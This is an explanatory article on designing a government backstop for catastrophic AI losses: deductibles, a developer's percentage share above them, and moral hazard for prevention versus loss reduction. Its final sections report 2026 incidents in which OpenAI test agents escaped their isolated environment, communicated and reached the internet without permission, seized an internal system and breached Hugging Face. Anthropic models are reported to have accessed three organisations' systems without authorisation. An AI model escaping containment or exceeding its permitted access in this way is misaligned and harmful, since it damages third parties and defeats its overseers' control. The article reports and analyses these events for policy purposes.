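# Coinsurance above the deductible: how a public backstop can keep AI developers' incentives alive in very large losses

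## How a public backstop divides a catastrophic loss

A public backstop is a government promise to pay part of a catastrophic loss above a stated amount. Governments have usually made such promises after private insurers refused to carry the largest losses alone. The US Congress did so for nuclear accidents in the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 and for terrorist attacks in the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002 (TRIA). Britain set up Pool Re, a terrorism reinsurance pool, in 1993. Since 2024, some lawyers, insurers and policy researchers have proposed a backstop for disasters that advanced AI systems might cause, such as the collapse of critical infrastructure or a biological attack. Congress has not enacted any of them.

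The terms of a backstop determine who compensates the victims. They also affect how much AI developers spend on safety, because that decision depends partly on what an accident would cost them. If the government pays for all losses above a fixed amount, a developer has no financial reason to stop a very large disaster from growing larger. One remedy is to charge the developer a percentage of every dollar of loss above that amount.

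### Why private insurers stop short

Private cover for an AI catastrophe barely exists. In *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a September 2026 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), Gregory C. Allen puts the top limits on specialist AI policies at $25 million to $50 million per customer. OpenAI reportedly has up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, and Anthropic agreed to pay a $1.5 billion copyright settlement from its own funds. More than 60 property and casualty insurers have filed to exclude AI risk from ordinary business policies, and state insurance commissioners have reportedly approved over 80% of requests for such exclusions.

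The largest AI companies would gladly pay for billions of dollars of cover, but "it just doesn't exist on planet Earth", according to the head of the AI insurer Testudo, whom Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle* quoted in October 2026. Anthropic likewise warned investors in a stock-market filing, which National Law Review's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question* discusses, that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

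Insurers hold back partly because they have little loss data, which time may fix, and partly because many customers could claim at once, which is harder to fix. An insurer can promise a thousand customers more in total than it could pay at once, because their fires and lawsuits come at different times. A defect in one widely used AI model could cause losses for all thousand at once. Three model providers account for over 80% of deployments, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include insurers, academics and staff of Anthropic and OpenAI. RAND's *The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies five mechanisms by which AI could cause losses to accumulate across different lines of insurance.

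Insurance cover of a few billion dollars would leave most of a $100 billion AI loss uninsured. CSIS reports that the insurance-law scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey disagree that AI is so hard to insure, and expect a dedicated market to develop as it did for cyber risk. Trout and colleagues think cover in the billions is achievable by 2030 if insurers build shared data, standards and testing. Both views may well be right about everyday AI losses, such as leaked records and bad advice.

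A developer might not be able to pay such a loss itself, either. A writer in Lawfare, a legal-affairs publication, points out that no single firm could pay the full damages of a large enough catastrophe, and for scale cites an estimate that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion. Lawyers call a party "judgment-proof" when the damages it owes exceed what it can pay. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, argues that AI developers are already judgment-proof to some extent, so legal liability alone will not make them careful enough. The richest developers could pay many ordinary claims, but a developer's market value depends largely on the models it sells, and that value would probably fall just as claims from a catastrophe came in.

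That leaves the government, which in practice stands behind such losses whether or not it has promised to. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, argues that a government cannot credibly commit to refusing relief to disaster victims or letting a critical industry fail. An explicit scheme at least lets it collect contributions and set conditions in advance. The withdrawal of insurers can also harm the wider economy. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, insurers excluded terrorism from their policies, and Trout and colleagues recount how airlines and builders whose loans required that cover had to stop work. They suggest that if insurers withdrew in the same way after an AI catastrophe with about $100 billion of direct damage, the economy could, in the worst case, lose several trillion dollars of output.

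### The terms, and the payment rule

When one party pays for harm that another can prevent, the second may take less care, a problem called moral hazard. A backstop creates this risk, but so does the unspoken expectation of a rescue, which is why Trout thinks a well-designed scheme could reduce moral hazard compared with having none. Even a backstop that never triggers could weaken care, because the developer chooses its precautions while the promise is in force and before anyone knows whether a disaster will come. CSIS argues in favour of a backstop that it would never trigger, and so would cost the government nothing, if the optimists about private insurance are right, but this doesn't rule out an effect on the developer's behaviour.

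Insurance contracts limit moral hazard by leaving part of the loss with the insured, here the developer. The developer pays the first part of a loss in full, and this part is called the deductible, or retention. The developer's share is the percentage it pays of any loss above the deductible. A contract may also cap the developer's share by limiting the dollar amount it pays above the deductible, per event or per year.

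Insurers usually call such a share coinsurance, but the word has several meanings. Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026), in *We Don’t Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, define coinsurance in the US terrorism programme as a percentage of claims above the deductible, up to a maximum. That is the sense that matters for a backstop. Elsewhere the word can mean the dollar amount that the insured bears, so "coinsurance of 10%" and "coinsurance of $9.5 billion" might describe the same contract. In commercial property insurance it often refers to a penalty for underinsuring. A typical clause requires the owner of a building to insure it for at least 80% of its value. An owner with a $10 million building must then buy $8 million of cover. If she buys only $6 million, the insurer pays six eighths of a partial loss, or $1.5 million on a $2 million fire, before any deductible. The clause is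 meant to make owners buy enough insurance, and has little to do with how carefully they guard against fire.

Write L for the loss, D for the deductible and c for the developer's share. With no cap, the developer pays

min(L, D) + c × max(L − D, 0)

and the government pays

(1 − c) × max(L − D, 0).

min(L, D) is the smaller of the loss and the deductible, so it rises with the loss until the loss reaches D and then stays at D. max(L − D, 0) is the amount by which the loss exceeds the deductible, or zero if it does not. The developer's and the government's payments always add up to L. If c is zero, the developer has a plain deductible and the government pays all the excess. If c is 100%, there is in effect no backstop. If the developer's payment above the deductible is capped at K dollars, it becomes the smaller of c × max(L − D, 0) and K.

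The rule depends on three assumptions. First, L includes only harm for which the developer is legally liable, which would exclude most of the trillions in output that the economy might lose because people are frightened. Second, the developer has enough money to pay its share. Third, the developer pays the deductible itself. If it insures the deductible, it pays a premium instead, and taking more care then lowers its costs only as far as the insurer can observe that care and price it.

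### A $100 billion example

Suppose a developer has a 1% chance each year of causing a $100 billion loss. Its deductible is $5 billion, and it pays 10% of any loss above that. If the disaster happens, the developer pays the first $5 billion plus 10% of the remaining $95 billion ($9.5 billion), for a total of $14.5 billion. The government pays the other $85.5 billion.

The same terms divide losses of other sizes as follows, in billions of dollars.

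| Loss | Paid under the deductible | Paid as the developer's share | Developer's total | Government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| 20 | 5 | 1.5 | 6.5 | 13.5 |
| 100 | 5 | 9.5 | 14.5 | 85.5 |
| 200 | 5 | 19.5 | 24.5 | 175.5 |

The developer pays the $5 billion deductible plus 10% of the loss above it, so its share of the total loss is more than 10%. It pays 32.5% of a $20 billion loss, 14.5% of a $100 billion loss and a little over 12% of a $200 billion loss.

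The yearly probability of a disaster matters beforehand, when the developer weighs the cost of a precaution against what it might save, but it doesn't affect how the loss is divided afterward. A 1% yearly chance of losing $100 billion is an expected loss of $1 billion a year, of which the developer's share is $145 million and the government's is $855 million. These figures are illustrative, and no published proposal uses them.

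### What the AI proposals would make developers pay

Most plans for an AI backstop start from the layered structure of the US nuclear scheme, the Price-Anderson Act. According to Trout and colleagues, ordinary insurers cover roughly the first $500 million of an accident, the nuclear industry collectively covers about the next $13 billion, and the government comes in above that. The industry pays its share through assessments after an accident, so a reactor operator may have to contribute to the cost of one at another company's plant.

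Stetler (2025), in *Reinsuring AI*, adapts this into three tiers. Developers of frontier models, the most capable ones at a given time, would have to buy private liability insurance. An industry-run pool would cover recurring losses short of catastrophe, and federally backed reinsurance would cover extreme ones. His middle tier therefore differs from the nuclear one, which covers the rare accident that exhausts ordinary insurance. The abstracts of the working paper and the published article give no dollar boundaries between the tiers and no percentage of an extreme loss that the developer would bear. Henson (2025), in *Government-Backed Insurance for Artificial Intelligence Technologies*, also bases her proposal on Price-Anderson and adds a pricing model for the cover. Her abstract doesn't mention such a percentage either.

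CSIS proposes that Congress prepare a backstop but introduce it in stages, since nobody can calibrate one responsibly until a national database of AI incidents has produced some loss data. Federal money would sit above a private retention and an industry-funded pool. The statute would have to define in advance which model failures count, how large the combined losses must be and who certifies the event. CSIS illustrates the risk of loose wording with the dispute between the drug company Merck and its insurers over whether a war exclusion applied to the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack. The dispute concerned about $1.4 billion and was not settled until January 2024.

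The plan is less clear about who would hold the retention. A nuclear accident happens at one plant with one operator, whereas a defective AI model could injure the customers of thousands of businesses that built it into their products. CSIS accepts that an AI scheme would need a new way of allocating the retention along that chain. It wants both insurers and developers to keep a financial stake, but it doesn't set the size of the developer's stake or specify any percentage above the lower layers. It cites a sketch of about $500 million in private retention and a pool in the low tens of billions, which it attributes to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*. Those amounts need some caution because, where that report discusses government backstops, its $500 million and $13 billion are the layers of the existing nuclear scheme.

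Trout and colleagues offer their own hypothetical "coverage tower" for AI catastrophes, with proportions they call illustrative. They discuss four possible components. One is a mutual, an insurer that the frontier developers would own and use to cover each other. Another is catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose money if a specified disaster occurs. The other two are a liability regime that could pass an insolvent developer's unpaid damages to the rest of the industry, and a government backstop.

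Several of these proposals put developers' money at risk beneath the government's layer. Dattani (2026), in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, argues for the mutual because companies with their own money in the pool would enforce standards and review one another's incidents. In the comparable scheme that Trout and colleagues describe, however, the government absorbs the losses above the private layers, perhaps in return for security requirements, transparency or premium contributions. They do not include a requirement that developers pay a percentage of those losses, but they call their treatment preliminary, so the omission is hardly a considered rejection.

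Trout's earlier scheme, from 2024, would require every developer training a model above a set threshold of computing power to join a government indemnification programme and pay a fee for each training run, based on the estimated risk. A government agency would put a value on the harm in various disaster scenarios, and a regular survey of experts, including the developers, would supply the probabilities. Respondents would also predict one another's answers, and would earn more for giving answers that proved more common than predicted, a method known as the Bayesian Truth Serum. A respondent who expects enough of the others to answer honestly would profit most by doing the same.

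Developers have a motive to understate the danger, since a higher estimate means a higher fee. Trout suggests excluding each developer's estimate from the calculation of its own fee and having independent experts make up the great majority of those giving estimates. Pricing is still the hard part of any such plan. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) suggests that prediction markets could also help a government price its premiums, but concludes that they need considerable work before they would be usable.

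In the companion paper on nuclear power, Trout proposes mandatory private insurance for catastrophes that are still insurable and government schemes for those that are not. He specifies neither a deductible nor a percentage of the loss for the government programme. The developer would pay a fee before any disaster instead of a share of the damage afterwards.

None of the four main proposals, as presented, states what percentage of losses above its layer the developer would owe. Designers of other backstops treat this as a standard item. In a public comment to the US Treasury, the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2026) called for a federal reinsurance programme for cyber losses with "defined retention and coinsurance parameters", a cap on total liability and a way to recover public money afterwards. The AI proposals may not have reached that level of detail yet, and their designers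 have little political reason to hurry. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) rates a TRIA-style backstop highest among the available structures for capacity to absorb extreme losses but lowest for near-term political prospects, because no AI disaster has yet forced a deal.

If a statute required the government to pay the whole excess and mentioned no share for the developer, c would be zero. In the example, the developer would then pay $5 billion of the $100 billion loss, and the government would pay the other $95 billion.

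## What a deductible rewards and what it does not

With a plain $5 billion deductible, a developer pays $5 billion whether the loss is $20 billion or $200 billion, so it saves nothing by reducing a loss that still ends above $5 billion. It saves the full $5 billion if it avoids the accident altogether, and part of that if it keeps the loss below $5 billion.

Economists' standard names for these two kinds of care come from Ehrlich and Becker (1972), *Market Insurance, Self-Insurance, and Self-Protection*. "Self-protection", usually called prevention in this field, lowers the probability of an accident, and "self-insurance" lowers its size. Because insurers also use "self-insurance" to mean going without insurance, Parra and Winter (2023) write "loss reduction" instead in *Optimal Insurance Contracts under Moral Hazard*, a survey of the theory.

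A burglar alarm prevents thefts, while not owning expensive silverware reduces the loss if a thief gets in. Fire sprinklers reduce the damage from a fire but don't make one less likely. Nobody can prevent an earthquake, so every precaution against earthquakes is loss reduction. Some precautions do both. A driver who slows down on an icy road is less likely to crash, and will crash less badly if it happens.

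Ehrlich and Becker thought that insurance would usually discourage self-protection if insurers couldn't observe it. In a passage quoted by the blog Healthcare Economist, they explain that insurance mainly narrows "the differences between incomes in different states", where a state is a possible outcome. With a pure deductible of $5 billion, a developer is still $5 billion poorer if an accident happens than if it doesn't, but it is no poorer after a $100 billion accident than after a $50 billion one.

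### Adding up a loss in layers

A formula from actuarial mathematics makes this exact, and it also works for contracts more complicated than a deductible. Lee, in *The Mathematics of Excess of Loss Coverages and Retrospective Rating*, describes two ways of calculating an expected loss. One is to multiply each possible loss by its probability and add the results. The other is to cut the loss into layers and work out how likely the loss is to reach each of them. For the layer between a and b dollars, the expected loss is

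∫ P(L > x) dx, taken from x = a to x = b.

P(L > x) is the probability that the loss exceeds x dollars, and the integral adds up these probabilities across the layer. Both methods give the same total, but the layer method is simpler when a contract treats different parts of a loss differently.

In the running example, we can divide the $100 billion loss into a hundred layers of $1 billion each. The loss has a 1% chance each year of reaching any given layer, so each layer accounts for $10 million of the $1 billion expected annual loss.

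The other ingredient is the share of each further dollar that the developer pays. Write h(x) for its share of the dollar that takes the loss past x. Assa (2014), in *On Optimal Reinsurance Policy with Distortion Risk Measures and Premiums*, defines the same kind of function for the part of a loss that an insurer passes on to a reinsurer. The developer's payment for a loss L is the sum of h(x) over every dollar from zero to L. It pays its share of a given dollar only if the loss gets that far, which happens with probability P(L > x). Its expected payment is therefore

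∫ P(L > x) × h(x) dx, taken over all x from zero upwards.

Under a pure deductible, h(x) is 1 below D and 0 above it. The developer pays for the first five layers at $10 million each, so its expected payment is $50 million a year. If it also owed 10% of the excess, each of the other 95 layers would add $1 million, for the total of $145 million given earlier.

Care lowers P(L > x), the probability that the loss exceeds x. Preventing accidents lowers it by the same proportion in every layer, because an accident that never happens causes no loss in any of them. Making accidents less severe lowers it only in the layers that the loss no longer reaches. In both cases the developer gains only in layers where it bears some of the loss (h(x) > 0), which under a pure deductible are the layers below D.

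Assa requires that neither side's payment ever fall as the loss grows, and says this rules out moral hazard because both sides feel any increase in the loss. A pure deductible meets this requirement, but above the deductible D the insured pays nothing more as the loss grows. The requirement prevents either side from profiting from a larger loss, but the insured can still be indifferent to one.

### Two precautions of equal public value

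Suppose the developer is considering two precautions. Precaution A halves the yearly probability of the disaster, from 1% to 0.5%, and leaves the loss at $100 billion. Precaution B leaves the probability at 1% and halves the loss to $50 billion. Each would save society $500 million a year on average.

| | Yearly probability | Loss if it happens | Expected total loss per year | Developer's expected payment per year |
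|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1% | $100 billion | $1 billion | $50 million |
| Precaution A | 0.5% | $100 billion | $500 million | $25 million |
| Precaution B | 1% | $50 billion | $500 million | $50 million |

Precaution A saves the developer $25 million a year, but precaution B saves it nothing because the government was paying for all the layers of loss that B removes, those between $50 billion and $100 billion.

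A developer that considered only these savings would spend up to $25 million a year on A and nothing on B. It might also choose a much less useful precaution over a better one. For example, cutting the probability by a tenth would save the developer $5 million a year and society $100 million, while containing the loss at $6 billion would save the developer nothing and society $940 million a year.

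The reward for prevention is small too. The developer gets $25 million of the $500 million that A is worth, or 5%, because its deductible is 5% of the loss. If A cost $100 million a year, the developer would decline to adopt it even though society would benefit. A pure deductible preserves the incentive to prevent accidents only in proportion to its share of the loss, and even $5 billion is a small share of a very large loss.

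Reducing a loss saves the developer money only if it brings the loss below the deductible. A measure that contained the disaster at $3 billion would save the developer $2 billion per accident, or an average of $20 million a year, while saving society $970 million a year. But nobody knows in advance how well a containment measure will work. Suppose it has a one in ten chance of holding the loss to $1 billion and otherwise fails completely. The developer then saves $4 million a year on average and society saves $99 million. So a pure deductible can give developers a small reward for measures that might stop an accident early, but it gives them none for measures that reduce a catastrophic loss without bringing it below the deductible.

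Legal scholars have studied the same payment rule for a judgment-proof company, which pays the smaller of the loss and the value of its assets. Dari-Mattiacci and De Geest find in *Judgment proofness under four different precaution technologies* (2005) that the effect on such a company's care depends on whether it can reduce the probability of the accident, the magnitude of the harm, or both. They add in *When will judgment proof injurers take too much precaution?* (2006) that the company may benefit from replacing other precautions with ones that make accidents less probable. A developer that adopts A and neglects B would do much the same, except that here the government compensates the victims.

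### When a deductible alone is the best contract

Economic theory nevertheless offers a serious argument for the pure deductible. Holmstrom (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, proved that it is the best insurance contract under the following conditions. The insured takes care at some cost to itself, and the insurer can see the loss but not the care. The insured is risk-averse, meaning that it would rather pay a fixed sum than face a gamble with the same average cost. The insurer is risk-neutral, meaning that it cares only about the average cost. Most importantly here, care changes the probability of an accident but not its size.

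If the insurer could see how careful the insured is, it could require care in the contract and bear the whole risk. Since it can't, it has to make the insured pay something when an accident happens. Holmstrom argues that the insured should pay more when the outcome is stronger evidence of carelessness. If care affects only the probability of an accident, and not its size, it makes small and large accidents less likely in the same proportion. An accident is then some evidence of carelessness, but a large accident is no stronger evidence than a small one.

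An example shows why the payment should then be flat. Suppose an accident is equally likely to cost $20 billion or $100 billion. One contract charges the developer $5 billion in either case. Another charges $2 billion for the smaller accident and $8 billion for the larger, which also averages $5 billion.

A risk-averse developer dislikes the second contract more. If the gamble between $2 billion and $8 billion is as bad for it as a certain payment of $5.5 billion, the insurer could replace the gamble with a flat $5.5 billion. The developer would be no worse off and would take just as much care, since an accident would be as unpleasant as before. The insurer would collect an extra $500 million per accident on average, and it could pass some of this back through a lower premium. The same change can improve any contract in which the developer's payment varies with the size of the loss, as long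 as care can't affect that size.

The argument needs adjusting for losses smaller than the flat charge. If the charge is $5 billion and the loss is $3 billion, the insured would be better off not reporting the accident and paying the $3 billion itself. Parra and Winter therefore assume that the insured cannot be forced to report an accident. Under that assumption, the insured pays all of any loss below the flat charge and pays the flat charge for any loss above it, which is a pure deductible.

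Holmstrom reaches a different conclusion when care also affects the size of the loss. He shows that if more care makes every size of accident less likely, the best policy still includes a deductible, but the insured may also owe a further amount that depends on the loss. A pure deductible is the special case in which that amount is zero.

### The opposite result for loss reduction

Parra and Winter then consider care that affects only the size of the loss. Their example is a homeowner in an earthquake zone, who can strengthen the house or buy cheaper furniture but can't prevent an earthquake. The best contract for her is close to the reverse of a deductible. The insurer pays small losses in full, and she bears part of the large ones.

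Making a homeowner pay because an earthquake has happened would be pointless, since she couldn't have prevented it. But the size of her loss is evidence of how careful she was, so she should bear more of it as it grows, provided that larger losses are stronger evidence of a lack of care. In theory, she should even receive more than her loss when the damage is slight. That would tempt people to damage their own houses, so Parra and Winter limit the payment to the loss. The resulting contract covers losses fully up to some critical size and partially above it.

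If the developer in the earlier example can turn a $100 billion accident into a $20 billion one, the flat $5 billion charge gives it no reason to do so. Under the contract that charges $2 billion for the smaller accident and $8 billion for the larger one, it would save $6 billion. That variation in the charge was pure waste when care affected only the probability of an accident, but it creates the incentive when care can also reduce the size of the loss.

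Parra and Winter conclude that deductibles are relatively inefficient when moral hazard concerns the size of the damage. They don't recommend that insurers pay every small loss in full, and they point out that real contracts don't look like this. The same reading seems right here. An AI developer presumably has some influence over whether an accident happens, so a backstop that charged it nothing for small accidents would give up the incentive that a deductible provides.

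Parra and Winter also describe a contract under which the problem disappears. Some credit cards insure travellers against delayed baggage, and the insurer cannot know what the delay cost each traveller. Parra and Winter treat the cover as a fixed payment, so a traveller who packs the essentials in her hand luggage receives the same amount and keeps the full benefit of planning ahead. Under a deductible, the insured pays a fixed amount and the insurer bears every dollar above that. A government could in principle copy the baggage policy and pay a fixed sum for any certified AI disaster, but this would leave the developer with all the uncertainty about the size of the loss, which is the risk it is least able to bear.

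### Does an AI developer dislike risk?

Both results depend on the insured's risk aversion. Holmstrom notes that a risk-neutral insured can bear the whole loss and take the right amount of care, which avoids the moral hazard problem but leaves no reason for insurance in these models. A risk-averse insured dislikes variation in what it pays, so a good contract varies the payment only where this improves care. For prevention, the payment shouldn't vary with the size of the accident. For loss reduction, it should, but the insured still bears only part of a large loss.

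This may not describe a large company. Parra and Winter call corporate insurance a long-standing puzzle, since shareholders can spread their money over many companies and so have little reason to fear a loss at any one. They suggest that companies often buy insurance for the insurer's expertise in managing risk. If an AI developer were close to risk-neutral over sums it could afford, the gamble between $2 billion and $8 billion would be hardly any worse for it than a certain $5 billion. Holmstrom's reason for preferring the flat payment would then be weak, even if every precaution were preventive.

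A developer is more likely to be risk-averse about losses that threaten its survival, because managers would lose their jobs and a bankruptcy could destroy much of the company's value. But the case for a public backstop doesn't depend on developers being risk-averse. The theorems identify the contract that is best for the insured when the insurer breaks even, whereas a government may charge too little to break even and also has to consider harm that the law doesn't require the developer to compensate.

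### The case for a pure deductible

Defenders of the pure deductible can cite its simplicity as well as Holmstrom. The developer knows the most it could owe for an accident, so it can set money aside, insure part of the sum and tell investors how much is at stake. Once everyone agrees that the loss has passed $5 billion, the developer and the government have nothing left to dispute with each other, even if the courts take ten years to value the rest. A percentage share would give them a reason to dispute every further billion.

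Some justifications for deductibles are unrelated to care. Martinon, Picard and Raj, writing about health insurance, list three standard reasons for deductibles, which are the cost of handling claims, the moral hazard that Holmstrom studied, and the cost of verifying losses. Assa reaches a related result for reinsurance. In his model, the best contracts assign each layer of loss entirely to one side or the other, so a percentage share of a layer is never necessary. Apart from moral hazard, these arguments leave out hidden care. They can explain why a policy shouldn't pay small claims and why a risk-averse insured wants full cover for large ones, but they don't show how full cover affects the insured's efforts to keep a loss small.

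The best argument for a deductible is that a government can raise it until prevention pays. A developer will adopt a precaution if its yearly cost is less than the reduction in probability multiplied by the deductible. If precaution A costs $20 million a year, a deductible of $4 billion is just enough. If it costs $100 million, the deductible has to be $20 billion. A prevented disaster also needs no containment. Someone who believes that any AI catastrophe will be enormous, whatever anyone does, could reasonably conclude that only its probability is worth influencing. Holmstrom's theorem would then apply directly.

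Raising the deductible does much less to reward precaution B. With a deductible of $20 billion or even $50 billion, B saves the developer nothing, because the reduced loss is still at least as large as the deductible. At $60 billion, B would save the developer $10 billion per accident, or $100 million a year, which is a fifth of its value to society. The developer would receive the full value only with a deductible of $100 billion, and then the government would pay nothing. A deductible can reward containing a very large loss only if it extends through the layers the backstop was meant to cover, and it would probably exceed the developer's assets long before that.

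Even for prevention, a government can't assume that a somewhat higher deductible will produce somewhat more care. Arnott and Stiglitz (1988) show in *The Basic Analytics of Moral Hazard* that effort is not generally a steady or continuous function of a policy's terms, even in the simplest model of an insurance market. The arithmetic for precaution A avoids this difficulty only because it assumes a risk-neutral developer making a single yes-or-no decision.

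Besides setting a deductible, the government could require containment measures as a condition of cover and send inspectors to check them. Parra and Winter point out that moral hazard wouldn't arise if a contract could specify the insured's care in every respect. Holmstrom proves that any information about care, however imperfect, can improve the contract if it is free to collect and use. His result applies to inspectors' findings, but also to the size of a loss when care affects that size. A contract that ignores the size of a loss above $5 billion therefore discards evidence about care that the government will have to collect anyway to pay the victims.

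The government could also charge a developer higher fees after an accident. In a two-period model, Parra and Winter find that the prospect of higher premiums improves care if accidents help insurers learn which customers are riskier. If insurers already know how risky each customer is but can't observe their care, repeating the contract changes nothing. The threat is also weaker for a $100 billion disaster, because the developer may not survive to pay the higher fees.

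### After an accident has begun

The case for a pure deductible is weakest once a disaster is under way. Some disasters unfold over days or weeks, and what the developer does in that time may affect the final loss more than anything it did before. Suppose a faulty model has already caused $8 billion of damage and the total will reach $100 billion if the model stays online. The developer could stop the damage now by taking the model offline for a week, which would cost it $200 million in revenue. With a $5 billion deductible, it owes $5 billion either way, so shutting the model down would leave it $200 million worse off, even though the rest of society would be $92 billion better off.

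If the developer had faced the same choice when the damage stood at $3 billion, it could have saved $2 billion of its deductible by giving up $200 million in revenue. The reward for stopping shrinks as the damage grows. At $4.8 billion, the saving only just covers the lost revenue, so the financial incentive to shut down disappears slightly before the loss reaches the deductible. In the layer formula, the loss is by then almost certain to fill every layer the developer pays for, and shutting down can only lower the probabilities in layers the government pays for.

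Once an accident has started, the developer can only reduce the loss. The final size of the loss then depends partly on how the developer responds, and a contract that ignores the size can't reward a good response. This undermines the use of Holmstrom's theorem even if all precautions taken in advance are preventive. Holmstrom extends his model to an insured party that learns something new after signing the contract and before choosing how to act, and he finds that the contract should weigh the incentives in each situation that party might face. A developer watching a disaster spread is in one of those situations, and probably knows more about the danger than the government did when it set the terms.

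Economists use the term "ex post moral hazard" for changes in behaviour after a risk has materialised. Acquatella and Marone note in *Risk Protection Value of Moral Hazard* that researchers have studied it widely in health, disability and unemployment insurance. The usual example is a patient who spends too much on treatment because the insurer pays for it. An AI developer would instead be tempted to spend too little on containment, because it would pay for containment itself while the government paid for the damage. Parra and Winter find that the best health insurance policy has the patient pay part of the cost of each further treatment. Whoever makes decisions after the event still needs a stake in their consequences, but under the backstop a developer has none once it has lost its whole deductible.

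The developer may have other reasons to act. Customers might leave, prosecutors might bring charges, regulators might order a shutdown, and most engineers would want to stop the harm anyway. But these pressures would exist however the loss was divided, so they aren't a reason to prefer a pure deductible over a contract that also charges the developer for part of the excess. Regulators would also have to understand the accident well enough to order a shutdown in time.

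## Which precautions by an AI developer limit the size of a loss

A developer that can take a faulty model offline controls how long the damage lasts. If developers had no such control, a payment that grew with the loss would only charge them for bad luck, and there would be little reason to make them pay a share of losses above the deductible.

When damage happens through a model on the developer's own servers, the loss is roughly the number of customers affected times the daily damage to each times the number of days until someone stops it. Suppose a defect costs 1,000 businesses $10 million a day each, and the developer takes ten days to stop it. The loss is $100 billion. If the developer had supplied only 100 businesses, or had stopped the damage after one day, the loss would have been $10 billion. If it had done both, the loss would have been $1 billion, well below the $5 billion deductible.

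### Sorting the precautions

Whether a measure counts as prevention or loss reduction depends on when the accident begins. The payment rule covers only harm to others for which the developer is liable, so the first such harm is a natural starting point. If a developer notices its software probing a network and stops it before it reaches anyone else's computers, the developer has prevented an accident. If it stops the software an hour later, the software may already have harmed someone, in which case stopping it only reduces the loss.

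| Precaution | Effect on the probability of an accident | Effect on the size of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Lowers it, if the developer acts on the results | Some, by showing which uses to restrict |
| Security of model weights | Lowers it, by preventing theft | Indirect, by keeping a shutdown possible |
| Staged or restricted access | Lowers it, because fewer people can misuse the model | Lowers it, because fewer systems are exposed |
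| Usage monitoring | Lowers it, when it catches an attempt before any harm | Lowers it, by shortening the time to detection |
| Revoking access, shutting down agents | Little, unless it comes before any harm | Lowers it |
| Incident response | Little | Lowers it |
| Prompt disclosure | Lowers it for other developers, who can check for the same fault | Lowers it, because victims can protect themselves |

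Testing before release is mostly prevention. It tells the developer what a model can do, and a developer that finds a dangerous ability can withhold the model or train it differently. But a test can also cause an accident. Developers often switch off a model's usual safeguards to measure its full hacking ability, and in 2026 agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems during such tests. (Agents are AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own.)

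Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run a copy. A developer can't shut down a copy on a thief's computers, so securing the weights against theft also protects its ability to contain a later accident.

Staged access means releasing a model to a few customers first and to more as experience accumulates. Economists of accident law would call this mainly a change in the level of activity rather than in care. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* illustrates the difference with a driver, who can drive fewer miles or drive each mile more cautiously. Restricting access costs the developer revenue, and under a pure deductible the developer may get little in return. In the example above, going from 100 customers to 1,000 raises the possible loss from $10 billion to $100 billion, but the developer still pays only $5 billion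 and keeps all the extra revenue.

A developer needs monitoring as well as the power to shut a model down, because it can't stop harm it hasn't noticed. Three model providers dominate the market, which worries insurers but also means that very few companies need to act to stop the damage. However, a shutdown would harm hospitals and banks that rely on the model, since they would lose it without warning, and a developer that suspects a false alarm will hesitate to shut it down.

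Much of incident response is preparation. Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers approve panels of technical specialists in AI incidents beforehand, so that a policyholder doesn't have to look for help while the damage grows. They also want insurers to work with model providers to monitor policyholders' controls. Developers would pay for much of this preparation before any accident, although the benefit comes afterward, as a smaller loss.

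### How quickly developers reacted in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test got out of their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. According to OpenAI's August technical report, the agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems between July 11 and 13 and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI's security monitoring flagged activity in the company's own systems on July 19. The next day, OpenAI linked this activity to the break-in and told Hugging Face. It disclosed the break-in publicly on July 21.

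By then the attack was over. On July 16, Hugging Face had announced in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it had detected the intrusion, removed the attacker and replaced the stolen credentials, without knowing whose agents were responsible. METR, an independent evaluation organisation, investigated the agents' behaviour with Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged messages and about 700 of them joined the attack. The attack wound down after many of their runs ended on July 12, and the investigators don't know why so many ended then. Hugging Face's response and the end of those runs limited the damage to the company, and OpenAI's response came too late to limit it.

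OpenAI had several earlier chances to intervene. In late May an internal team noticed agents communicating and reaching the internet without permission, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), but the people who later led the incident response didn't know how significant this was. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the staff on call advised that the test could continue. On July 5 OpenAI found that agents had taken control of an internal system and took that system offline. It resumed hacking tests on July 7, and agents were back on the internet on July 8. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed some warning signs and failed to act on others. Stopping the agents at any of these points would have prevented the breach at Hugging Face.

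After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic began reviewing its own tests on July 23. It stopped all its hacking tests that day and had identified three incidents by the next day. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, it disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations, in incidents going back to April. It had notified the organisations on July 27, although it was still trying to reach one when it published. The other two had not noticed anything. In one incident, a harmful software package was publicly available for about an hour and ran on 15 systems before the package registry's automatic security checks removed it.

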